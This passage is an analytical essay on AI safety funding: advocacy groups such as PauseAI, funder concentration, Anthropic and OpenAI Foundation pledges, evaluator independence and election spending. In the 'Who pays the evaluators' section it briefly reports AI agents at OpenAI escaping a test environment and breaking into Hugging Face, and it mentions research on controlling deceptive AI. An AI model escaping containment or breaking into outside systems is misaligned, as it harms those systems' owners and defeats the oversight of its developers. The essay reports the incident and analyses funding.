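When Williams started writing about the closure, he believed that funders broadly opposed advocacy. He changed his mind somewhat after several people familiar with the funders told him that the Center had mostly caused its own problems. The mistake they mentioned most was hiring too quickly. Some employees ended up in jobs that didn't suit them, the team lacked technical expertise, and people disagreed about its direction. Two founding members left early. For a time, Green-Lowe was drafting legislation, managing the staff and writing all the funding applications himself. Williams had little to do with the fundraising, so he was partly relying on what others told him.

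One of the people who left said another reason was that Congress seemed less likely than before to pass significant AI legislation in the next few years. Funders may have made the same judgement. Doubts about the team or about Congress would explain the sudden change better than a long-standing dislike of advocacy, which should have kept donors away in 2024 as well.

Funders also had a legitimate reason to be more careful with advocates than with researchers. A bad research paper usually just wastes the funder's money, but a clumsy campaign can tie AI safety to one party or help pass a bad law. Williams reported that Congress fully repeals fewer than one law per two-year session on average, so a bad law could last a long time. He thought climate change might have become partisan partly because its advocates had neglected one of the parties. The Center tried to avoid this by building relationships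 with both parties, and in April 2025 it rewrote its bill for Republicans, with more private auditing and less bureaucracy. Williams also pointed out that AI would enter politics whether or not anyone funded careful advocates.

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, was evidently willing to pay for lobbying. It made large grants to both the charitable and the lobbying arms of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a more moderate group. The group concentrated on bills with wide support, such as more money for a federal agency to develop voluntary AI standards. The Center also endorsed such bills but thought that voluntary standards would fail, because a single company could undermine them by ignoring them.

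Either channeling or a simple preference for well-run organisations could explain why the moderate lobbyists got the large grants while the ambitious ones closed. The comparison can't separate the two, because the Center was both more ambitious and, by its own staff's account, less well run. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported it several times, so ambition alone didn't put off every donor. Several people told Williams they would be excited to see a better-organised successor. If one appeared with an excellent team and still couldn't raise money, the case for channeling would be much stronger.

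### PauseAI and Open Philanthropy

The Center wanted the government to have the power to pause AI development, while PauseAI wants an actual pause. Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as an online chat group. It now has volunteers in more than 15 countries and calls for a treaty to stop anyone training the most capable general-purpose systems, with inspections and a permanent body to enforce it. Its leaders say briefings alone are not enough. A member of the European Parliament told them she agreed with their position but needed more public support to act on it. Skocpol similarly argued that the climate policy insiders of 2009 had too few organised voters behind them.

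PauseAI US is a separate organisation run by Holly Elmore, who spent a decade organising effective altruists and worked at Rethink Priorities before leaving to campaign for a pause. Elmore says that Open Philanthropy told her in 2023 that it would not explore a pause, either as a policy or as an advocacy cause. She calls its reasons "nonsensical" and attributes the refusal to its ties to the AI company Anthropic. She also says many effective altruists followed the funder's lead.

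This is only her side of the story, and Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published its reasons. Luke Muehlhauser, the former MIRI director who was then running Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, came closest to an answer in November 2024, when he posted a list of common misconceptions about its grants (*lukeprog's Quick takes*, 2024). He did not mention Elmore or PauseAI. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of what it looked at, often because another funder would be more suitable, and that most of the outside guesses he had seen about its reasons were wrong.

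Muehlhauser also wrote that most of the team's money had gone to training people and to basic research, "rather than work that advocates for specific interventions". He defended this as a sensible response to how much about AI risk was uncertain. His account is better evidence for Green-Lowe's complaint than any of the headcounts, since it comes from the funder. He added that grantees often disagreed with one another and with his team, and that some regularly criticised the leading AI companies, though he thought such criticism was too rare.

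He and Elmore disagree less about the danger than one might expect. In another post, Muehlhauser said he had believed since 2010 that if anyone built superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone would probably die or lose most of their power, though he was less sure after taking other people's views into account. He thought people who were convinced of it should say so "loudly and repeatedly", because lack of political will was the greatest obstacle. But he credited most of the concrete progress so far to dozens of people who had worked behind the scenes for years on efforts such as chip export controls and government AI safety institutes.

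The head of the largest funder's AI policy team believed in the danger and welcomed public alarm, yet mostly funded insiders. A sincere view about which tactics work could by itself explain this, without any wish to protect a company. Elmore's explanation could still be right, because people can come to favour the tactics that suit their friends.

Muehlhauser's team also came to depend less on whoever applied. In late 2025 it advertised for recruiters to find founders for new projects, so that it could "fill the most important gaps", according to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. The Garland Fund made a similar change in 1929, when it stopped taking applications and began to design its own programme, though Muehlhauser's team still invited people to propose ideas. If the team decides that strict legislation is one of the gaps, the search could produce the successor to the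 Center that Williams hoped for, though the funder would have chosen the new group's leader.

### Where the pause campaign found its money

The pause campaign continued despite Open Philanthropy's refusal. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore told members of an effective altruism forum that a political group like hers could not get money from many of the usual charitable sources, so individual gifts could make a large difference. Manifund's *PauseAI US* page lists a $90,000 gift from around the end of 2024, along with gifts of $400, $850 and $5,000. Elmore has also named the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among her funders. The institute, which distributed Musk's $10 million in 2015, has since received a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin.

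In May 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) announced $200,000 for raising public awareness. The grant would cover 45% of the group's basic annual budget, which Elmore had recently put at $440,000, or 20% of the $1 million she hoped to raise. She thinks her finances are healthier than most effective altruism charities' because no single funder controls her mission. She can criticise Open Philanthropy as harshly as she likes, but a group that gets nearly half of its basic budget from one institute has some reason to care what that institute thinks.

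The international PauseAI had less money. By mid-2026 the whole federation had spent under $600,000 in three years, or less than $200,000 a year. It told donors that its money would run out in October, that it needed $300,000 a year to survive, and that it could use $3.5 million. The French branch was in a stronger position, with more than 100 paying members and its own staff. Paying members gave the Sierra Club some independence from large donors, but the French branch has too few to raise much money this way.

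### A split over tone

The two organisations share a name, and people often confused them. Elmore publicly condemns people who work for AI companies, and sometimes people in AI safety who are friendly with them. When the international PauseAI appealed for money on the effective altruists' forum in mid-2026, a commenter objected that nobody could judge it without knowing what the American group was doing. By early September, PauseAI had withdrawn its endorsement of the American group's leaders. In an email quoted in the discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, it said that attacks on people's character were incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence.

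Money may have played a part. One person in that discussion said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had blocked all money for advocacy and for anything resembling a call for violence, defined so broadly that it covered jokes. According to this person, the fund had more or less told PauseAI that it could not have money because of this rule, which made PauseAI anxious not to upset large donors. If the fund did adopt such a rule, it had changed a great deal since it supported the Center for AI Policy.

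PauseAI had only a month or two of money left when it dropped an ally that donors disliked, which suggests it was guessing what funders wanted. It also had reasons unrelated to money. It is trying to build a broad coalition for a treaty, and a volunteer in the discussion said that Elmore's approach had made people in Britain reluctant to join. Others thought PauseAI's principle was mistaken, since a movement has to be able to say that someone is untrustworthy. Without letters between PauseAI and its funders, like those Francis found for the NAACP, we can't tell how much money influenced the decision.

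Violence had already become a sensitive subject. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that PauseAI and a more disruptive group, Stop AI, both faced questions afterwards. Elmore says she had expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. Stop AI was unlikely to make PauseAI look more reasonable by contrast, because people could easily confuse the similarly named groups.

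### Pause and advocacy groups at the end of 2026

The campaign grew quickly in 2026 even though it was short of money. In February about 300 people marched in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta, which PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest so far. In October protesters around the United States, including some outside OpenAI's headquarters, called for a freeze on rapid AI development (KQED, *Freeze AI Now*, 2026). *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people came to a PauseAI rally on 21 November. PauseAI had expected to run out of money in October, so it must have found more or carried on with very little.

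Large grants can't explain this growth, because the pause groups had hardly any. The civil rights movement also grew before most of its foundation money arrived. Public worry about AI is a more likely cause. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) cites polls in which large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia thought AI was advancing dangerously fast. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer for PauseAI, more than it could easily take in. A few more paid organisers might therefore achieve a lot, which is the most persuasive part of its case for money.

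Opinion within AI safety has also been moving toward public campaigning. Wiblin works for 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism and is best known for its career advice. In November 2026 he argued that the public as a whole could probably influence AI more than AI companies could, and suggested ways for ordinary people to press their politicians. Elmore has complained that effective altruism is now about working at an AI company or wanting to, and someone who agreed with her criticised 80,000 Hours for advertising safety jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI.

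Funding has changed more slowly. In November 2026, Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots advocacy was arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control, in January 2026 and ran it until August, so this is the view of someone who has had to raise money for such work. The group wants to make AI safeguards an election issue by 2028, and it too was still looking for money. Gates worries that groups used to having little money will hesitate to act even when they have a good opportunity.

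Advocacy as a whole is less neglected than it was when Williams made his estimate. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026, political action committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of election money. A donor who wants strict laws can now support candidates instead of lobbyists or marchers. Such donations help the people who write bills but don't pay anyone to organise a local PauseAI group.

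### Groups that work on present harms

Other organisations focus on harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, surveillance and bad working conditions. Some of their leaders have argued that talk of extinction distracts from these problems. They could say so without risking their income, because it came from other donors.

These donors include several older foundations that shaped civil rights and environmental advocacy. Ford and MacArthur were among the first funders of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded in 2021 after a dispute with Google over a paper on the dangers of large language models. The institute began with $3.7 million. The Omidyar Network, set up by the founder of eBay, has supported work on AI and the public interest for years. In October 2025, Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar, Packard and six other funders announced Humanity AI, a coalition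 that plans to spend $500 million over five years.

That comes to $100 million a year, five times Williams's rough guess for direct advocacy in AI safety and about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving directed to the field in 2025. The comparison slightly overstates the coalition's contribution, because its subjects include education, culture and work as well as regulation, and some of the money may be grants that its members would have made anyway. Relying on ten funders is safer than relying on one, but these ten share a plan, like the climate foundations allied around *Design to Win*, and one of them, MacArthur, has already stopped funding another field, nuclear security.

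Separate funding has probably made AI safety and work on present harms less like rivals than the strands within AI safety are. When Open Philanthropy gave a large grant to a policy research centre, an advocate could reasonably think the money might have gone to lobbying instead, but it was never likely to go to a group that studies biased hiring software. If Good Ventures had been the only large source of money for all work on AI, groups concerned with present harms would have had to persuade people who mainly feared catastrophe. Those groups would probably have been smaller, or would have talked more about catastrophe themselves.

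The strands have nevertheless begun to work together. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. A Pro-Human AI Coalition now has more than 50 member organisations. Its founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, whose Project Liberty campaigns for people to control their own data. On 5 December 2026 Extinction Rebellion, which had lost most of its large donors years earlier, marched through London with Pull The Plug to demand regulation of AI and a halt to the expansion of data centres.

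PauseAI organised its February march with groups concerned about present harms. It says that at the meeting afterwards, people who had come because of those harms ended up supporting a pause without any prompting. PauseAI has an interest in believing this. If it happens often, donors who pay for work on surveillance or jobs will also increase support for a pause, even if they don't want one themselves.

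## Money from AI companies and their shareholders

When Williams estimated how little AI safety money went to lobbying, he had to guess that the field received about $800 million a year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives a firmer basis for the total. It lists what 13 funders gave in 2025, about $566 million in all, and what they expect to give in 2026, about $1.85 billion. Most of the expected increase comes from donors who own, or have owned, shares in the companies whose products the field is trying to make safe.

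### Funding in 2025 and 2026

| Funder | Main source of its money | 2025 (millions) | 2026, expected (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna | $409 | $1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60 | $200 |
| Macroscopic | Not given | $30 | $100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | Not given | $100 |
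| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35 | $64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $15 | $40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 | $20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Partly Coefficient Giving | $0 | $11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German investor | Not given | $10 |
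| Manifund | Donors who use its website | $6 | $8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Various donors | $1 | $4 |
| Total | | $566 | $1,852 |

On these figures, the concentration index falls from 0.54 to 0.33, equivalent to going from 1.8 equal-sized funders to 3. Coefficient is giving far more, but its share drops from 72% to 54% because the other funders' combined giving has grown faster.

Some of the 2026 figures are little better than guesses. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large part of OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that covers biosecurity and young people's use of AI as well as the safety of AI models. By November it had not published a list of the grants. Without the foundation's $250 million, the index for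 2026 would be 0.42, equivalent to 2.4 funders of equal size.

Coefficient's billion matters most, and it does not include biosecurity. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient is on track to commit over $1 billion this year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far. Manifund's profile describes the billion more broadly, as money for catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics. The 2025 figure does need adjusting. Manifund's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks more broadly, whereas Coefficient's own total, on the same basis as the billion, was $351 million. With that total, the 2025 index is 0.50, the value for two equal funders.

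Manifund also warns that some money appears in two rows. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in AI safety, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 and now passes some of its money on in small grants. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he and Tallinn are both funding Lightcone Commons. To remove the double counting, we can credit each man with his own gifts, use their first pledges to Lightcone Commons, and leave BlueDot out. The index then rises only slightly, to 0.35, or the equivalent of 2.8 equal funders.

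The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process was no smoother with a second donor. The head of the company that runs it admitted that the 2026 round had caused confusion and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications that evaluators recommended did not go ahead. The company also said it did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, which partly supports PauseAI's complaint about the fund's rules.

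### Pledges and payments

The $1.85 billion is mostly commitments, and grantees will spend some of it years from now. Coefficient's 2026 grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. These are firm grants to named groups, unlike the much larger sums that people now associate with AI philanthropy.

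Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that valuation, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). In February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* had put the same pledge at $37.8 billion. Because the founders promised a percentage of their equity rather than a fixed sum, the pledge's value roughly tripled in nine months as the company's valuation rose, and it could also fall with the share price.

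In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic also commits 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a stake that would be worth over $70 billion at the offer price. The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises another 50%. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the announcement with the company's stock-market filing, explains that the price must close above the threshold on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, so a brief spike would not count.

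Anthropic has already transferred the first 5%, but only to a subsidiary it wholly owns. Until the board approves another arrangement, it decides what the fund pays out and to whom. No outside charity has a claim on the shares yet, and the shares carry no votes for now. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), such shares generally gain voting rights when transferred to an unaffiliated outsider, which would include an independent charity. But the co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so the charity would still have little influence over the company's conduct.

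Employees' gifts are further along. Roughly half of Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees take part in a scheme under which the company matches the shares they pledge. The matching cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025. The company says all these promises together cover about 20% of its shares. The fund accounts for 5% and the founders for about 7.5%, which leaves perhaps 7% or 8% for employees and the match, worth something over $100 billion. This is a rough estimate because Anthropic hasn't published the split.

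Very little of that money can be donated yet, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will then put shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor can recommend grants later. The donor cannot take the money back, but groups may not receive it for years.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants are small compared with its wealth. It owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake that AI Coachella Valley (2026) valued at roughly $220 billion in June. The foundation set a goal of $1 billion in grants over a year, across all its programmes. Manifund cites a September report that the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million.

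| Source | Promise or holding | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their equity, $112 billion at the offer price | The pledge names no recipients |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, over $70 billion | The shares are in a subsidiary of Anthropic |
| Anthropic's employees | Part of their shares, matched by the company | Matching cost $541 million in 2025 |
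| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% of OpenAI, roughly $220 billion | Nearly $200 million paid |

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees held about $370 billion meant for philanthropy. If they gave away a tenth of it each year, that would be $37 billion. AI safety would get only part of this, since charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are also seeking money from these donors, and one Anthropic co-founder is about to give to an American children's savings scheme. But that part could still transform the field. Five per cent of $37 billion is $1.85 billion, as much as the 13 funders together expect to give in 2026.

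There are good reasons to doubt the $37 billion figure. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, pointed out that giving money away well is hard and does not happen automatically. Coefficient, for example, says staff time is its main constraint, and it now usually requires only one person besides the lead investigator to approve a grant. It approved $10 million for a mathematician's new AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation.

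The expected money is already affecting the field. Coefficient cites the possible arrival of many new donors as one reason to spend faster now, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums. This makes sense if the donors arrive, but if they don't, groups that doubled in size to prepare for them will have to ask the same few funders to cover their larger payrolls. FTX's grantees also planned around a fortune that disappeared, although most of them had at least received a definite promise.

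### When several donors hold the same shares

Suppose six funders each give a field $300 million a year, or $1.8 billion in all. On the concentration index they count as six independent sources. But two of them made their fortunes from AI shares, so $600 million of the field's income depends on the share prices of one industry. If those shares halve in value and both donors halve their giving, the field loses $300 million, a sixth of its income and the same amount it would lose if one funder left.

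The two donors might have lost as much if they had owned unrelated businesses, but they would have been less likely to lose it at the same time. Suppose any one fortune has a one in ten chance of halving in a given year. Two unrelated fortunes will both halve in the same year about once a century, while two fortunes made of the same shares will do so about once a decade. The average loss is the same, but when both donors hold the same shares, a grantee dropped by one can't turn to the other.

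It is hard to say how much of the real $1.85 billion depends on AI shares, though the OpenAI Foundation's money plainly does. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021, according to the essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic, but the status of their stake is rather unclear. A New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reported that the couple moved it to a nonprofit in early 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Their spokesman would not say which nonprofit.

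Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, asserts that it was Good Ventures, that the stake is now worth more than $7.7 billion, and that it makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. If so, the largest funder in AI safety depends heavily on the value of one AI company. But Bass's figures come from a social media post, and other accounts trace most of Coefficient's past giving to the couple's Facebook fortune. This uncertainty keeps grantees from planning for the risk.

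In the extreme case, where we count Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons as a single source, the 2026 index is 0.56, equivalent to 1.8 equal funders. That is no better than the 2025 figure with every funder counted separately. Grouping the 2025 funders in the same way gives the equivalent of 1.6, so the field has still become a little more diverse, but much less than it appears from the longer list of funders. Actual diversity is probably higher, because these funders hold different mixtures of assets and a rich foundation can keep up its grants through a bad year.

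Berger calls Anthropic's employees "just [a] bunch of individuals", and a few thousand of them donating individually would score as very diverse on the index, even though they would all hold the same shares. Many would also need advice about where to give, and Anthropic's executives already favour Coefficient, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The new wave could have thousands of donors but only a few organisations choosing the grants, whereas the FTX Future Fund had one source of money and more than 100 people deciding how to spend it.

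A field can partly protect itself by finding donors whose wealth comes from other sources. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and says no single donor dominates. By August 2026 it had raised over $60 million that year and hoped to reach $100 million, which would be about 5% of the listed total.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that independent scrutiny of AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", so that money for checking AI would dry up just as the case for checking it grew stronger. Whether that is right depends on why AI companies' shares fall. If they fall because an AI system has caused a disaster, the field would lose money when it needed it most. If they fall because progress has stalled, the danger may have shrunk along with the budget. Relying on donors who get richer when AI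 advances quickly even has an advantage, since that is when the work is most urgent, but nobody can choose what causes a crash.

### Who pays the evaluators

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI called in two outside groups to investigate. One was METR, which tests powerful models for dangerous abilities, often before release. The other was Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to deceive their users. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

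Redwood had received $36.6 million from Coefficient the previous November, and Coefficient has since recommended more than $70 million over two years. Its earlier finances show how uneven income can be when an organisation relies on a few large grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found that Redwood's yearly revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood kept working by spending its savings. The fall may not mean that funders had withdrawn, because a nonprofit can record a multi-year grant as income in the year it is awarded. Still, an organisation with that pattern of income depends heavily on the decisions of its main funders.

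Bass thinks such groups cannot judge Anthropic fairly. In Bass's account, METR's funders depend on Anthropic shares, so METR can't risk hurting the company, and the same money pays for alarming journalism that creates demand for METR's work. The first claim is a reasonable worry. The second makes the theory hard to test, because Bass could attribute a reassuring report about Anthropic to loyalty and a frightening one to marketing.

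The investigation at OpenAI doesn't fit the theory very well either. Redwood's main funder had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, so any bias from that money would probably have made Redwood too hard on OpenAI.

Bass and *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, both critical of the field's funding, also disagree about METR. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR deliberately moved away from Open Philanthropy, which had given its predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022. It sought money from the Pew Charitable Trusts and several other foundations so that it would not depend on any single source. This is sensible, and would protect METR if a report offended one donor. But it doesn't fully answer Bass's objection, because several donors could all hold the same shares. A ban on money from AI companies wouldn't either, because their investors could still donate. To rule out this conflict, an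 evaluator would have to ask what its donors own, and few charities have enough funding to be that selective.

METR depends on the companies for access to their unreleased models. Nobody can test such a model without its maker's permission, and no law obliges the maker to give it. Resource dependence theory applies almost perfectly, because METR badly needs access that each company can refuse and nobody else can supply. An evaluator that never had to raise money would have the same problem.

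SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices, gets most of its money from Tallinn, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. It consistently ranks Anthropic first, but has lowered the company's score in stages, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The cuts suggest that Anthropic can't rely on friendly treatment, but they don't show that the ranking is fair, because a company can lose points and still come first if its rivals score worse. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes the modest and convincing suggestion that SaferAI should publish a conflict-of-interest policy, as medical researchers have to when a drug company pays them.

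In October 2026, Coefficient announced that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI or biosecurity companies, they will by default donate all their shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. The rule is meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy grants independent of any financial interest in the companies. Critics could still argue that Coefficient has an interest in the shares' value because it wants the charity to do well, but this interest is much weaker than if it owned the shares. The rule doesn't address staff members' personal relationships.

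### Personal ties

Anthropic's founders and the people who built Open Philanthropy have long known one another. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in Shultz's *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, became involved with GiveWell in 2008 and wrote for its blog in 2010. He became a good friend of Karnofsky, later the head of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky married Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. Amodei and Chris Olah, two of the four advisers in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, later helped found Anthropic. Moskovitz was an observer on Anthropic's board.

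*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had affected Coefficient's grants, but objects that nothing would prevent it from doing so. That may be too strong, since Karnofsky no longer works at Coefficient, but even without instructions from him, a grantmaker may feel uncomfortable funding an attack on a former boss's employer. Elmore gave this explanation for Open Philanthropy's refusal to support a pause. Shared views would also lead to the same grants without any pressure, and the two groups have had ties for so long that it is hard to find a time when they thought differently.

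Shultz objects more to how alike the donors are than to corruption. Shultz thinks Anthropic's sale of shares has enriched people who are too sure they know best how to help everyone else. Many donors with similar training and friends might well overlook the same things, even if none of them owned shares. The climate foundations that shared a plan in 2007 did something like this when they all passed over nuclear power.

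Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient works for Anthropic's benefit. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith, adding that Coefficient did not have the same personal stake in the rivalry between the AI companies. His main defence is that groups like Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy, because governments move slowly, their AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and companies should not regulate themselves. He also expects regulators to hire some of the people trained through philanthropy.

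This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Coefficient should stop funding evaluators, since the alternative in 2026 was probably fewer evaluators rather than more independent ones. It is a weaker answer to the critics who want disclosure rules and a wider range of donors, because Coefficient could accept both demands and still fund Redwood.

The donors' use of their money is more informative than their friendships. Tallinn, who invested early in Anthropic, asks the Survival and Flourishing Fund to support speed limits for AI, off-switches, liability laws and committees with veto power. He has offered at least $5 million towards a prize for getting AI companies to inspect one another. Moskovitz said on the day Anthropic's shares went on sale that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing". Neither man sounds like an investor protecting a share price. However, both were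 rich before Anthropic existed, so they have less reason to worry about its share price.

Employees may feel differently. Much of their wealth is in one company, their colleagues are their friends, and they would lose their jobs as well as the value of their shares if a law halted their work. In that respect they would be closer to the gas executive behind Chesapeake's gifts to the Sierra Club than to Bloomberg. Pledging the shares to charity only partly removes this conflict of interest, because a donor who plans to buy bed nets with the proceeds still wants the share price to rise. Few of these donors would probably fund protests against their own employer. They could still give generously to research on making AI safe, and that strand could then outgrow the others without any donor attaching conditions.

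Coefficient's largest recent grants fit the same pattern, going mostly to technical research. Coefficient is also encouraging grantees to raise salaries to compete for talented people, and it thinks that many of the best founders for new projects now work at the leading AI companies. Some of them probably do, but people in a field that recruits from those companies, pays salaries closer to theirs and depends on their shareholders' gifts will find it easier to see the problem as the companies' engineers do.

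### Election spending

Anthropic has also funded political work directly. It gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a nonpartisan group that educates the public about AI and promotes safeguards, according to Anthropic (2026). The group may not use any of this money to influence the election of a candidate for federal, state or local office. A separate restriction prevents the Public Benefit Fund's shares from being used for lobbying or political giving, but Anthropic can still spend its other money on politics.

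Anthropic wants stricter policies than one might expect from an AI company. It thinks transparency is no longer enough, and that governments should be able to check companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules, and slow or block the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe. These proposals broadly resemble the bill that the Center for AI Policy promoted in Congress before it ran out of money. Anthropic's critics suspect that it wants rules smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. That suspicion is hard to confirm because the rules would bind Anthropic too, but the company is clearly not paying anyone to campaign for a pause.

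On the other side, Leading the Future, a group of political action committees backed by AI investors and executives, planned to spend $125 million. That is about three times Anthropic's $40 million, but the sums are not really comparable because Leading the Future could use its money to support and attack candidates.

The AI industry's campaign spending gained it little. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a post-election analysis in the newsletter Transformer, judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favouring AI safety had done well, and that AI had decided few votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

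The result is fairly good evidence that a large budget isn't enough to win on an issue that already worries voters, but much weaker evidence that the safety groups' money worked. A group that backs the winning party's candidates in a landslide will have an impressive record whatever it spends, and groups often choose candidates who look likely to win anyway. None of the results can be credited directly to Anthropic's $40 million, though advertising about the dangers of AI may have made candidates more willing to discuss those dangers.

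According to the same analysis, strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. The new Congress meets in January 2027, a few months before most of Anthropic's employees can sell or give away the bulk of their shares.
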